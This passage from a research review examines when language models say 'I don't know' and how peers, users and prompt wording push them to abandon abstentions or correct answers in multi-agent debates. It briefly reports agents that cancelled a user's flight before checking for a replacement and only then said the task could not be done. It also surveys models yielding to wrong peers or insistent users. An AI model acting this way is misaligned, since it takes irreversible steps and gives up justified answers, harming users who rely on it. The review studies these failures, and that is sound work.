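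Several differences could explain the conflict. Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models on questions about obscure facts. They also stated a reward for abstaining, such as 75% of the credit for a right answer, which is also the confidence below which a model should abstain. Wang and colleagues instead stated a penalty, *L*, from which a model has to work out that threshold as *L*/(1 + *L*). Their prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged guessing. However, a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that rewards and penalties give similar results. GPT-5-mini, one of Wang and colleagues' ten models, left most of SimpleQA unanswered, so its failure to abstain in their tests was not a general inability.

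Neither result justifies assuming that a model told "a mistake costs 3 points" will answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A designer can instead ask for a confidence figure and apply the threshold outside the model, which corrects for a model that answers despite low confidence. When Wang and colleagues applied a threshold this way to the recorded answers, scores under heavy penalties on Humanity's Last Exam improved for all ten models. Every score was still below zero because the confidence figures were too high, which an external threshold can't correct.

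### When the choice is whether to act

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can do harm before it reports any doubt. If a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, it should check for a seat before cancelling. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found that leading models sometimes cancelled the flight first and told the user they could not complete the request only after finding no suitable alternative.

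The test has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, so that an agent should act in one and hold back in the other. In 166 pairs, the agent can spot the problem from the instructions and the list of tools. In the other 97, the problem appears only once the agent starts work. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always holds back therefore scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

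Of 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right. Thirteen scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining, which agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found for questions.

For tasks that change something, the researchers checked both what the agent wrote and which tools it had used. An agent could cancel a flight and then decline the task, which would look like an abstention if only its messages were checked. Studies of abstention in groups of agents need both records for the same reason.

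### How these errors distort a study of peer influence

If a model abstains too rarely, a study of peer influence has few abstentions to track and many guesses that look like beliefs. Suppose a model invents a birthday and then switches to a peer's date. Researchers would record a harmful or beneficial revision, or perhaps conformity, although the model had no knowledge to give up. Prompt wording alone can determine how often a model abstains. At the rates Kalai and colleagues measured, GPT-5-mini would abstain on about 63 of 100 SimpleQA questions under a plain prompt, and on one or two when told to guess.

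Baseless abstentions make peers look more helpful than they are. A debate on true-or-false problems might allow "Unknown" in the first round but require an answer in the second. On problems like Ling and colleagues', about 66 of every 100 abstentions would then become right answers even if the peers contributed nothing. Without a control, researchers would credit all of those right answers to the discussion.

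Keeping the options the same in both rounds helps, but some abstentions still disappear just because the models are asked again. Ling and colleagues gave the models the same problems three more times, with "Unknown" still available and no peers. The models abstained all three times on 66.1% of the problems on which they had first abstained, and gave a definite answer at least once on the rest. A persistence rate such as Pitre and colleagues' 49.6% therefore can't be attributed to peers without a matching run in which the models answer twice without seeing any other replies.

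## Do "I don't know" answers survive a debate?

About half of "I don't know" answers last into the next round, according to the most direct evidence available, from Pitre and colleagues, who logged abstentions while studying why debates fail. The share that lasted ranged from 25% on questions about company finances to 89% on medical questions. However, the counts include blank replies, and they don't show how many of the agents that went on to answer were right.

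### How the debates ran

The agents were open-weight models ranging in size from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS-120B. The non-coding debates mostly followed the standard steps. From the second round on, the prompt showed each agent its previous answer and reasoning, along with its peers' replies, and asked it to keep or change its answer.

These prompts left little room for abstention. In runs without documents or tools, the first prompt included the instruction "If unsure, still choose the best short answer span," so an agent that abstained there went against its instructions. If the agents never agreed, a moderator picked the result, and it was instructed to choose the most likely answer. The group was therefore likely to end with an answer even if one agent abstained in all five rounds.

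Pitre and colleagues logged replies without a final answer as UNKNOWN. Of these replies, 52.7% contained reasoning about the question, 36.9% were blank, and 3.0% were clear formatting failures. The label also excludes some replies that express doubt. For example, the log would record "I'm not sure, but B" as B because it contains a final answer. The classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues used could count the same reply as an abstention because of the caveat.

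At least one UNKNOWN appeared in 46.3% of debates, but agents may still have abstained rarely. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine replies, so if the replies were independent, a 7% chance of an UNKNOWN in each would be enough to reach that figure.

### How persistence varied by task

Blank replies could distort persistence in either direction. Those caused by temporary faults would mostly become answers in the next round whatever the peers wrote, while those from a model that could not handle the prompt would persist. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the possible range of persistence for the other UNKNOWNs. The low end assumes that as many blanks persisted as the figures allow, and the high end assumes that as few did. Both assume that blanks were as common among the UNKNOWNs that had a next round as among all UNKNOWNs.

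| Dataset | Debates with an UNKNOWN | Blank, as a share of UNKNOWNs | Persistence | Possible persistence of the non-blank UNKNOWNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 49.8% | 10.2% | 89.3% | 88–99% |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 67.2% | 46.6% | 60.0% | 25–100% |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 42.8% | 43.0% | 48.0% | 9–84% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 39.9% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 0–78% |
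| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.7% | 19.6% | 36.4% | 21–45% |
| FinQA (company finances) | 25.0% | 54.2% | 25.0% | 0–55% |
| Overall | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.6% | |

The overall persistence rate matches the simple average of the rates for the six datasets, so each dataset apparently counts equally, however many UNKNOWNs it produced. Persistence also gives more weight to agents that keep abstaining. An agent that abstains in all five rounds adds four replies that persisted, while one that abstains in round one but answers in round two adds only one that did not. The share of agents that kept abstaining may therefore be well below half.

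Blanks can't explain the result on MedQA, but accuracy in the MedQA logs rose unusually far during debate. The first-round majority was right in only about 7% of debates, while the final answer was right in 63%. No other dataset shows a rise of more than about 20 points. Pitre and colleagues link the MedQA rise to discussions that drew more on evidence. Another possible explanation is that the software failed to extract many of the agents' answers, which the moderator could still read. In that case, some of the persistent UNKNOWNs were actually answers.

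More than three quarters of the UNKNOWNs on both MedQA and MMLU were responses with reasoning but no final answer, yet persistence on MMLU was only 36.4%. The agents' reasoning therefore does not by itself explain why abstentions lasted on MedQA.

Sticking with UNKNOWN may often have been the right response on MuSiQue, where groups given only the question were right in 12–18% of debates. With a 15% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of −0.70 even when *L*, the penalty for a mistake, is only 1. Pitre and colleagues observed that UNKNOWNs seemed most likely to persist in question-only runs. Giving agents tools or roles seemed to make them more likely to answer.

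On FinQA, three quarters of UNKNOWNs changed to a definite answer in the next round, although the groups were right only 44–51% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the new answers were right, but if they were right about as often as the groups, they gained roughly nothing on average when *L* = 1 and lost about a point each when *L* = 3.

### When a lasting abstention counts as a failure

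Pitre and colleagues also built a taxonomy of failures from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Small language models proposed and sorted the labels, which agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 200 debates. One label, "couldn't recover after unknown", applies when at least one agent abstains or outputs UNKNOWN and the group "fails to recover a substantive answer afterward". It applied to 739 of the failed debates (23%), including 37.3% of those with seven agents and 20.9% of the rest.

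Larger groups have more chances to produce an UNKNOWN, so this gap doesn't show that they handle doubt worse. If each agent has a 10% chance of abstaining, at least one will abstain in 27% of three-agent groups and 52% of seven-agent groups. The tasks also differed, since none of the reported coding and finance runs used seven agents. On the same questions, groups of seven still had more failures after abstention than groups of three. That comparison removes the difference in tasks, but not the larger groups' extra chances to abstain.

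The researchers used a stricter definition in a separate test of whether software could predict failures one round ahead in 304 debates, half of which ended with the right answer. A debate met this definition if an agent abstained before the last round and later either abstained again or copied another agent's answer without engaging with its evidence. A high rate could therefore mean that abstentions lasted or that they gave way to conformity.

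Of the 299 debates with a clear verdict, 92 received this label, and their final answers were split almost evenly between right and wrong. A simple rule that raised a warning whenever any agent abstained was correct 74% of the time. So after an agent abstained, another abstention or an answer copied without examination usually followed. It was much less common for all the agents that had abstained to go on to engage with the evidence and answer.

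The taxonomy treats lasting abstention as a defect throughout. Another of its labels, "low-signal contribution", covers both agents that abstain and agents that merely repeat others. Treating abstention as a defect makes sense if the only goal is to maximize right answers, since every question in these benchmarks has one, but it makes less sense if wrong answers are harmful. Suppose model A replies "I don't know" when asked for a birthday, while its peers persuade the group to report a wrong date. The taxonomy could tag A's abstention as part of the failure, but it has no label for an agent that gives up a justified "I don't know", and the nearest is a general label for guessing and unsupported assumptions.

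*EARS* (2026) takes the opposite view for systems in which specialised agents handle parts of a task, treating an agent's abstention as a signal that helps coordinate the others.

### Would the abstentions have lasted without peers?

Ling and colleagues found that some abstentions disappear when researchers simply ask the question again. Pitre and colleagues did not run this control, so it is unclear how much of their 50.4% commitment rate was due to peers.

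Studies of definite answers suggest that the correction could be large. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a second pass without peers removed most of the disagreement among agents. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models that interpret images and subtracted the changes each model made when it saw no peer replies. For five of the ten, the remaining tendency to abandon right answers was indistinguishable from zero.

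Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, used a design that would also work for abstentions. Each agent answered a question in one to three sentences, then answered it again after seeing nothing new, further answers as plain text, or the same answers attributed to six named people. Wrong peers misled the agents much more than right peers helped them. Researchers could run these conditions on questions a model had declined to answer, and measure how many abstentions it drops when simply asked again, how many it drops because of the content of an answer, and how many it drops because a peer holds that answer.

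In the same experiment, models acting as judges rated an identical answer differently when they could see what the peers had written. A model that sorts replies into answers and abstentions may have the same weakness, so it should see only the question and the reply.

"I don't know" answers may also be more likely to survive when agents can see their own earlier replies. Ni and Zou found that Qwen3.5-4B gave in to wrong peers on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Pitre and colleagues' agents could see their earlier replies, which may have helped their UNKNOWN answers last. The effect could be weaker for abstentions, though, because an agent that left its reply blank has no position to keep.

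### A 2023 debate among models trained to express doubt

In an earlier experiment, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (*Knowledge of Knowledge*, 2023) tested whether training models to recognise unanswerable questions would improve a debate. They paid crowd workers to write 3,437 questions that have no definite answer, such as which stock will perform best over the next ten years, and matched these with 3,447 similar questions that do. They then fine-tuned open Llama 2 models to answer the answerable questions and explain why the answers to the others may be unknown.

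In the debate, three copies of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter chat model answered questions over two rounds, as did three copies of the original model. The questions covered school and professional exams, common sense, grade-school science and legal chess moves. The fine-tuned group was more accurate and expressed more doubt. On the common-sense questions, for example, the share of replies that closely matched a phrase on a list, such as "It is not known", rose from 6.4% to 13.7%.

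Amayuelas and colleagues attributed the better results to the expressions of doubt, but they showed only that the two increased together. Fine-tuning had barely improved this model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, stayed at 0.74 on the team's own test questions and fell from 0.66 to 0.62 on an outside set. When tested alone, the model also answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly, 21% compared with 30% before fine-tuning. Some other effect of the training may have helped the debates.

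The experiment couldn't show whether abstentions survive, because every prompt required a final answer and every debate question had a correct one. In a published example, the question was "What is the process of going somewhere?" and the options included "car", "transporting" and "staying in place". One fine-tuned agent wrote that the question was too vague to answer accurately, then chose "transporting". Another chose "staying in place". After one exchange, both chose "transporting", the intended answer, and neither expressed any doubt. Losing the doubt did no harm here, but the example doesn't show what the agents would have done with a question that really was too vague to answer.

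### What happens after a confident wrong answer?

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) followed individual abstentions more closely in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, although in a conversation instead of a debate. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then asked each one again with passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. In one condition, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, stated confidently as if the model had just given it.

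Without that statement, Gemma-4-31B abstained on 383 questions. The researchers compared these with its replies to the same questions and passages when the wrong answer was present:

| Reply with the wrong answer in the conversation | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still abstained | 190 | 49.6% |
| Gave the wrong answer from the conversation | 160 | 41.8% |
| Gave a different wrong answer | 31 | 8.1% |
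| Failed to complete a usable reply | 2 | 0.5% |

All 191 of the new answers were wrong, so when *L* = 1, each replaced an abstention's score of 0 with −1. The persistence of 49.6% matches Pitre and colleagues' overall figure only by coincidence, since Gemma-4-31B was not among their agents and the two experiments used different questions and measured different things.

Gemma had already produced the wrong answer from memory, so it probably swayed the model more than a typical peer's answer would. Gemma might also have returned to it on some questions without any prompting. The researchers collected only one reply per condition, so they couldn't estimate how often that would happen. They also chose this comparison after seeing their main results.

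Two other models abstained more often under a different kind of pressure, in which a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. With the same kind of passages, abstention rose by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 21 points for Qwen3.5. Pagadala and colleagues point out that a model asked to confirm a claim may reply that it cannot, which would count as an abstention. Such replies are not always justified. In another test, the passages did contain the answer, and gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly before the user insisted on a wrong answer. It then abstained on 34 of them and adopted the user's answer on 19.

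### Most conformity experiments leave out "I don't know"

Few published experiments follow abstentions from one round to the next, and fewer still compare answerable with unanswerable questions. Many more studies examine conformity, but most give the model no way to abstain. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), for example, the model sees seven peers give the same wrong answer and must then reply with A, B, C or D.

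Requiring an answer makes scoring easy and keeps refusals from being mistaken for resistance to peers, but it also turns would-be abstentions into guesses.

Some designs exclude abstentions even without a forced choice. For questions with a right answer, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested only those the model had initially answered correctly. This ensures that any switch to a wrong answer replaces a correct one, but it also removes every question on which the model had abstained.

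Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, collected more than a million replies from 23 open-weight models. For nearly all models, software restricted multiple-choice replies to the four answer letters. The factual questions from SimpleQA allowed free replies, so models could abstain. However, the researchers sorted each model's first replies only into right and wrong. The models got about 9% of the SimpleQA questions right, so the 91% counted as wrong must include any abstentions.

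When four peers then gave the right answer, models switched to it on about 94% of the questions in the wrong group. Some of those switches may have been from "I don't know" and others from a mistake, but the published rates don't separate them. The researchers showed wrong peer answers only to models that had first been right, so even this very large experiment has no case of a model abstaining and then seeing a wrong answer.

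Some fact-checking debates allow a form of "I don't know." In *Tool-MAD* (2026), agents that find the evidence unclear or inconsistent must explain the uncertainty and give the verdict NOT ENOUGH INFO. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the judge can postpone a decision while rounds remain, but must choose between support and refute in the last round. Round-by-round logs from debates like the one in *Tool-MAD* would show directly how often a NOT ENOUGH INFO verdict persists.

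Results for the whole group cannot replace such logs, because a final abstention could come from an agent that doubted all along or from a rule that turns disagreement into abstention. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), for example, compares methods, some with several agents, by how often the final output is right on answerable questions and abstains on unanswerable ones. In one of these methods, a chair model abstains if any agent expresses doubt or disagrees.

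In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), the share of questions on which three agents reached no majority rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after one round of standard debate. This rise doesn't mean that the agents abstained, since each may have given a different answer with full confidence.

The results of any experiment that does track abstentions will depend heavily on the choice of models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models alone on multiple-choice science questions that allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. The rate was about 6% for the Gemini models, 36–49% for the Claude models, and 63% for ChatGPT Astra. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, every model abstained more often, but the increase was statistically significant for only two. A debate among the models that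 abstain most would provide plenty of abstentions to track, but many would be on questions where the right answer was among the options.

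## Are unsure models the ones that give way?

A model usually gives up an answer more readily on questions where it was unsure. But less certain models don't reliably give way more than others, and some very consistent models are among the easiest to sway. The pattern within a single model matters for abstention because a model with good reason to say "I don't know" is by definition unsure. If models yield more when unsure, peers will most easily talk them out of the abstentions that are justified.

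A model is sometimes right to give way when it is unsure. On a question with two options, an ideal reasoner that must answer switches to an independent peer's answer when the peer's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, so it should switch more often when it is unsure. Giving way is a problem when the peer isn't accurate enough to justify it. Nearly all the experiments below require an answer and measure how often it changes, so applying their results to abstentions requires a further inference.

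### Doubt within a single model

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured doubt by repetition. Their test, MUSE, has three steps:

1. A model answers the same multiple-choice question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4), and the researchers record the share *p* of replies that choose each option.
2. They combine the shares into a single number, the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits.
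3. In a separate conversation, the model picks one of four options. The user then suggests a fifth, which is always wrong, and asks the model to choose between it and its first answer.

Two examples show how entropy works:

- All 100 replies choose B: *H* = −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0 bits.
- Half choose B and half choose C: *H* = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit.

Guo and colleagues call a model certain about a question if the entropy is zero and uncertain otherwise, so one differing reply in 100 makes it uncertain. They tested seven models on economics and business questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and on medical questions about diagnosis and treatment. The table gives some of the switch rates, including the largest and smallest gaps.

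| Model and subject | Switched when certain | Switched when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, economics | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Granite 4.1 30B, diagnosis | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Average of seven models, economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Average of seven models, diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |

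Models switched more often when uncertain in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and subject, though sometimes by a trivial margin. Llama's 70-point gap on economics rests on few questions. Its overall switch rate of 9.9% implies that it was uncertain on only about 4% of the economics questions, or about 35 of 844. About two thirds of its switches therefore came on questions where it had been certain. Its uncertain answers were the most likely to change, but a safeguard that covered only those answers would have missed most of the switches.

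The pressure in MUSE came from a user, not a peer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* distinguishes sycophancy, in which a model gives in to the opinion of the person prompting it, from conformity, in which a model follows peers that merely agree with one another. The main MUSE runs used a neutral message, "Consider this alternative option", which is closer to a peer stating its answer than to a user insisting on one. Models generally switched more when the message attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

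MUSE also has no run in which the model reconsiders its answer without a new suggestion. A model that divides its replies between B and C may often change its answer anyway. This instability could explain some of the extra switching under uncertainty.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, found a similar pattern with a peer whose answers they scripted from the model's own ranking of the options. Across six sets of factual and opinion questions, the model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, 29% when the peer gave the model's last choice, and 3% when the peer agreed with it. When the peer gave the second choice, the rate was 9% on grade-school science but 58% on graduate-level science.

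The model switched answers most often when it had low confidence in its own answer and high "perceived confidence" in the peer. "Perceived confidence" is a misleading term because the peer never stated a confidence. Cho and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to the peer's answer before seeing the peer's response. Both measures therefore describe how evenly the model was divided between options, and a model switches most easily to an answer it already considered fairly likely.

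Peers that claim to be certain may be less persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo found that four wrong peers changed 71.0% of correct SimpleQA answers when they only stated their answer, but 58.3% when they claimed to be certain. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, describing the peer as better qualified had only a small effect. Models switched 51% of the time when the peer was said to have a graduate degree and 46% when it was said to have a high school diploma.

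### How much doubt is enough?

Kumaran and colleagues compared when Gemma 3 12B switches its answer with when an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. They asked Gemma which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told it that another model of known accuracy had chosen the other one. Gemma could not see its first answer when deciding whether to switch. The table shows the confidence level below which Gemma switched more than half the time and the level below which the ideal reasoner would switch.

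| Peer's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the peer is no better than a coin toss, so an ideal reasoner would never switch, because its confidence in the likelier of two options is always at least 50%. Gemma usually switched when its confidence was at or below 77%. With a penalty of *L* = 3, a model should abstain when its confidence is below 75%, and all of those cases would fall in the range where Gemma usually followed a peer that was no better than chance.

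Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer, and a peer that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Gemma's confidence should fall to 63%. It should then keep its answer if the penalty *L* is 1 and abstain if *L* is 3. It shouldn't take the peer's answer in either case, because that answer has only a 37% chance of being right. But Gemma usually did take the peer's answer when it was 80% confident. A forced choice between two answers leaves out the cases in which a peer's disagreement should change an answer to "I don't know".

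Gemma overreacted mainly to disagreement. Agreement raised its confidence by about 1.1 times the ideal amount, compared with a 2.6-fold overreaction to disagreement. Gemma also tended to stick to its own earlier answer, as Ni and Zou found with Qwen3.5-4B. After disagreement, it switched 39.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. With its answer visible and no advice, its confidence was about 21 points higher than the evidence justified. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement and tended to stick to its earlier answer.

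### Certain models that still give way

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* that certainty did not reliably keep models from giving way to a peer. Seven open-weight models judged whether texts were positive or negative and whether they were sarcastic or literal, and answered yes-or-no common-sense questions. Each model answered every item ten times alone. It then saw its own label and explanation beside a peer's opposing label and explanation, and answered again.

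The researchers measured how much the peer raised the probability that the model would choose the peer's label, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift). A model's average score across peers is its susceptibility.

Of the four largest models, Gemma 3 27B was both the most consistent on the sarcasm task and the most susceptible, with a susceptibility of 0.89. It gave the same label all ten times on 97.9% of texts according to the paper's table, or 99.95% according to its main text. GPT-OSS-20B gave mixed labels on 58% of the same texts, but its susceptibility was only 0.28.

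Across models and tasks, certainty and susceptibility rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The reported *p*-value of 0.036 is consistent with a calculation on 12 points, presumably the four largest models on three tasks. That is too few models to show that certainty makes a model easier to sway, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model chosen for its consistency will resist influence.

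The apparent conflict with MUSE arises largely because MUSE compares certain and uncertain questions for the same model, while the correlation compares whole models. Both patterns appear in Guo and colleagues' own diagnosis results. Gemma 3 27B was certain on about 90% of questions and switched on 41.0% overall, while Olmo 3.1 32B was certain on only about 40% and switched on 13.1%. Yet each model switched more often when it was uncertain. Gemma switched on 53.2% of its uncertain questions and 39.9% of its certain ones, and Olmo on 14.8% and 10.4%.

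This does not entirely remove the conflict, because Laustsen and colleagues also looked within models. Only GPT-OSS-20B showed an appreciable link between its certainty before and after seeing a peer. The other three large models gave mixed labels on only 1.4% to 7.5% of items, which left little uncertainty to study. Ten repetitions can also miss uncertainty, because a model that chooses an alternative 5% of the time will still give ten identical replies in about 60% of such tests. With 100 repetitions, all the replies would be identical less than 1% of the time.

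A model can also be consistent because of bias rather than knowledge. On the sarcasm task, Gemma favored one of the two labels, giving it on all ten tries for 91.6% of the texts, although the correct labels were split almost evenly. A label given to nearly every text carries little information about any particular one, so it made sense for Gemma to take a peer's answer into account. Peers improved performance more on this task than on any other.

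Accuracy seems to predict which models give way better than consistency does. Across the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested on MMLU exam questions, more accurate models gave up fewer of their correct answers to unanimous wrong peers (*r* = −0.64). The correlation was much stronger across the 57 subjects (*r* = −0.92), with models giving up fewer correct answers in subjects where they were more accurate. Model size did not affect the result.

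Hussain and Nielbo also tried to separate known answers from likely guesses. They counted a correct answer as known if the model kept it after one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, models abandoned 14.7% of the known answers and 73.4% of the other correct answers. This comparison is partly circular because a model that gives way to one peer will probably give way to four, so it overstates how well doubt alone predicts yielding.

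### Does the pairing matter?

How much an answer sways a model depends more on the model receiving it than on the peer giving it. In Laustsen and colleagues' results, susceptibility varied about twice as much across models and tasks as persuasiveness did, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. But influence within a particular pair could be lopsided. On the sarcasm task, Qwen 2.5 72B moved Llama 3.3 70B by 0.53, while Llama moved Qwen by only 0.13.

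Qwen's resistance depended on the prompt. When the researchers removed Qwen's own earlier answer and explanation from it, Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.76, while Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53. When they removed only the two models' explanations and kept the labels, Llama's influence rose to 0.53. Qwen also often became more likely to repeat its first label after a peer disagreed, which could protect a justified answer or entrench a wrong one.

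Pairing a model with a copy of itself makes it hard to separate the effects of familiarity and uncertainty. Two copies can disagree only on items where the model gives mixed labels, so these tests always use items on which the model is uncertain. On the sarcasm task, GPT-OSS-20B moved by 0.67 with a copy as its peer and by an average of 0.14 with a different model. Uncertainty might explain much of that gap, but it can't be the whole explanation for every model, since Llama 3.3 70B moved slightly less with copies of itself (0.51) than with other models (0.58).

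A model's partner therefore affects how far it moves, but whether we compare questions or models explains more of the conflict with MUSE.

### Changes that need no peer

Definite answers, like abstentions, sometimes change just because the model is asked again. A model that is equally likely to choose B or C will change its answer about half the time, even if it ignores its peers. Simply counting changed answers would therefore make unsure models seem to give way to peers that had no effect on them. Laustsen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the probability that the model would have chosen the peer's label anyway.

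In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o each answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions alone. They then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, they ran three separate second rounds from the same first answer: the agent reconsidered alone (the control), saw its peers' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning.

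The researchers count a change as instability if the agent changed its answer when reconsidering without peers. If the agent kept its answer then but switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' choices, they call the change strict conformity. In other cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer only when it also saw their reasoning.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
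|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the other 1,830 cases, 1,687 never changed and 143 fitted none of these patterns. So 37% of first answers changed with no peer involved, and seeing peers' answers changed 29.3% of the 3,277 that agents had kept after reconsidering. Without the control, the researchers would have counted 2,436 changes after agents saw their peers' answers, but only 960 of those (39%) met the stricter definition.

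The strict count is approximate. It excludes agents that change their answers when alone, though some of them may also respond to peers. Some of the 960 changes it includes may still be instability, because an agent that keeps its answer after reconsidering once might change it the next time.

The wording of the request also affects how often models change their answers. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. MUSE told models to "re-evaluate the question", which may have prompted some switching by itself.

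Instability also varied widely between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing those answers may have made it less likely to drift from its own. If so, someone who only compared its answers before and after it saw its peers' would attribute the changes to peer influence, even though the peers had reduced them.

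Confidence barely differed among the three main groups of answers in the GPT-4o experiment. The model gave its first answer an average probability of 84% when the answer changed without peers, 86% when it changed through strict conformity and 89% when it never changed. Within each group, the probabilities typically varied by about 20 points.

This result may not contradict MUSE, because the sample contained only questions on which copies of the same model disagreed. By MUSE's measure, the model is uncertain about these questions, so the experiment had already excluded most of the cases in which it was certain. The researchers also recorded the probability after the model had written out its reasoning, when it may already have settled on an answer.

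Doubt was a much better predictor in another test by Hao and colleagues, which covered a wider range of confidence. They took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had each answered correctly, then showed both models three anonymous peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned 5.1% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 2.9%. The models had initially been less confident in the answers they abandoned than in those they kept, by 1.3 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Qwen3-Plus.

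In the five-agent experiment, the strongest predictor of whether an agent gave way was how many peers agreed with it. Agents gave up 68.4% of the correct answers they had kept after reconsideration for a peer's wrong answer when no peer agreed with them, but only 6.3% when three did. Peer pressure could explain this difference, but the peers were copies of the agent, so their lack of agreement also shows that GPT-4o seldom gives that answer. The number of peers who agree therefore partly measures the model's own doubt, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that doubt from peer pressure.

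### Moving for reasons other than evidence

Guo and colleagues interpret switching when a model is certain as normative influence, or yielding to avoid conflict, and the extra switching when it is uncertain as informational influence. The pattern alone doesn't establish either explanation. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times may still switch because it treats a new suggestion as evidence that the answer is wrong.

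Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed that little of the effect depends on having someone to please. Six small open-weight models answered a question, then saw six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. When they were asked to double-check, with no answer suggested, they abandoned only 10.3%.

Attributing the six lines to numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. In a smaller test, describing the lines as coming from an unrelated random string produced far fewer changes than presenting them as evidence from a person, a database or a reference. Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational, meaning that the models treat repeated text as evidence even though repetition adds no evidence.

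Models' initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would change. In a pair with one changed and one unchanged answer, the changed one was typically the less confident 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even when models gave their first answer a probability above 99%, they abandoned it in 52% to 70% of cases. Confidence may predict so little here because the pressure was strong enough to overturn most of the confident answers too.

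Hu and Qu did not vary who would see a reply or what would depend on it, so their results don't rule out normative influence. Bito and colleagues tested it directly with their vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt placed the model in a meeting of 20 people and assigned it a private preference for one fruit. Other participants then said they preferred the opposite fruit, and the model voted. Bito and colleagues repeated each condition 120 times.

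Beyond the effect of a public ballot, five of the six models sided with their peers more often when the prompt said that the vote would affect later performance evaluations. GPT-5.1 reacted strongly to the prospect of evaluation but barely to the public ballot. Four models conformed more when the prompt said that the same group would keep working together. Llama 3.1 70B could not conform more, because it already voted with its peers every time on a public ballot. Only Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes. It also did not respond when the prompt said that the peers had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting.

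The extra movement can't come from better information about the fruit, since knowing about evaluation or future teamwork doesn't help the model judge which one suits the room. But the models may just have been predicting how a person in such a meeting would vote. That would still matter to a designer who describes agents as colleagues in prompts or mentions that someone will assess them.

The vote also had no right answer, so a model lost nothing by yielding, and the prompt assigned the model's preference. The experiment therefore did not test whether doubt makes social pressure more effective. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that it does, but their prediction has not been tested for abstentions. An experimenter could take questions that a model had declined to answer, show it the same peer answers under secret and public ballots, and offer "I don't know" on both. If the model abandoned more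 abstentions when the ballot was public, the difference would measure how much of its yielding was unrelated to the evidence.

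## Does doubt spread in a discussion, or only confidence?

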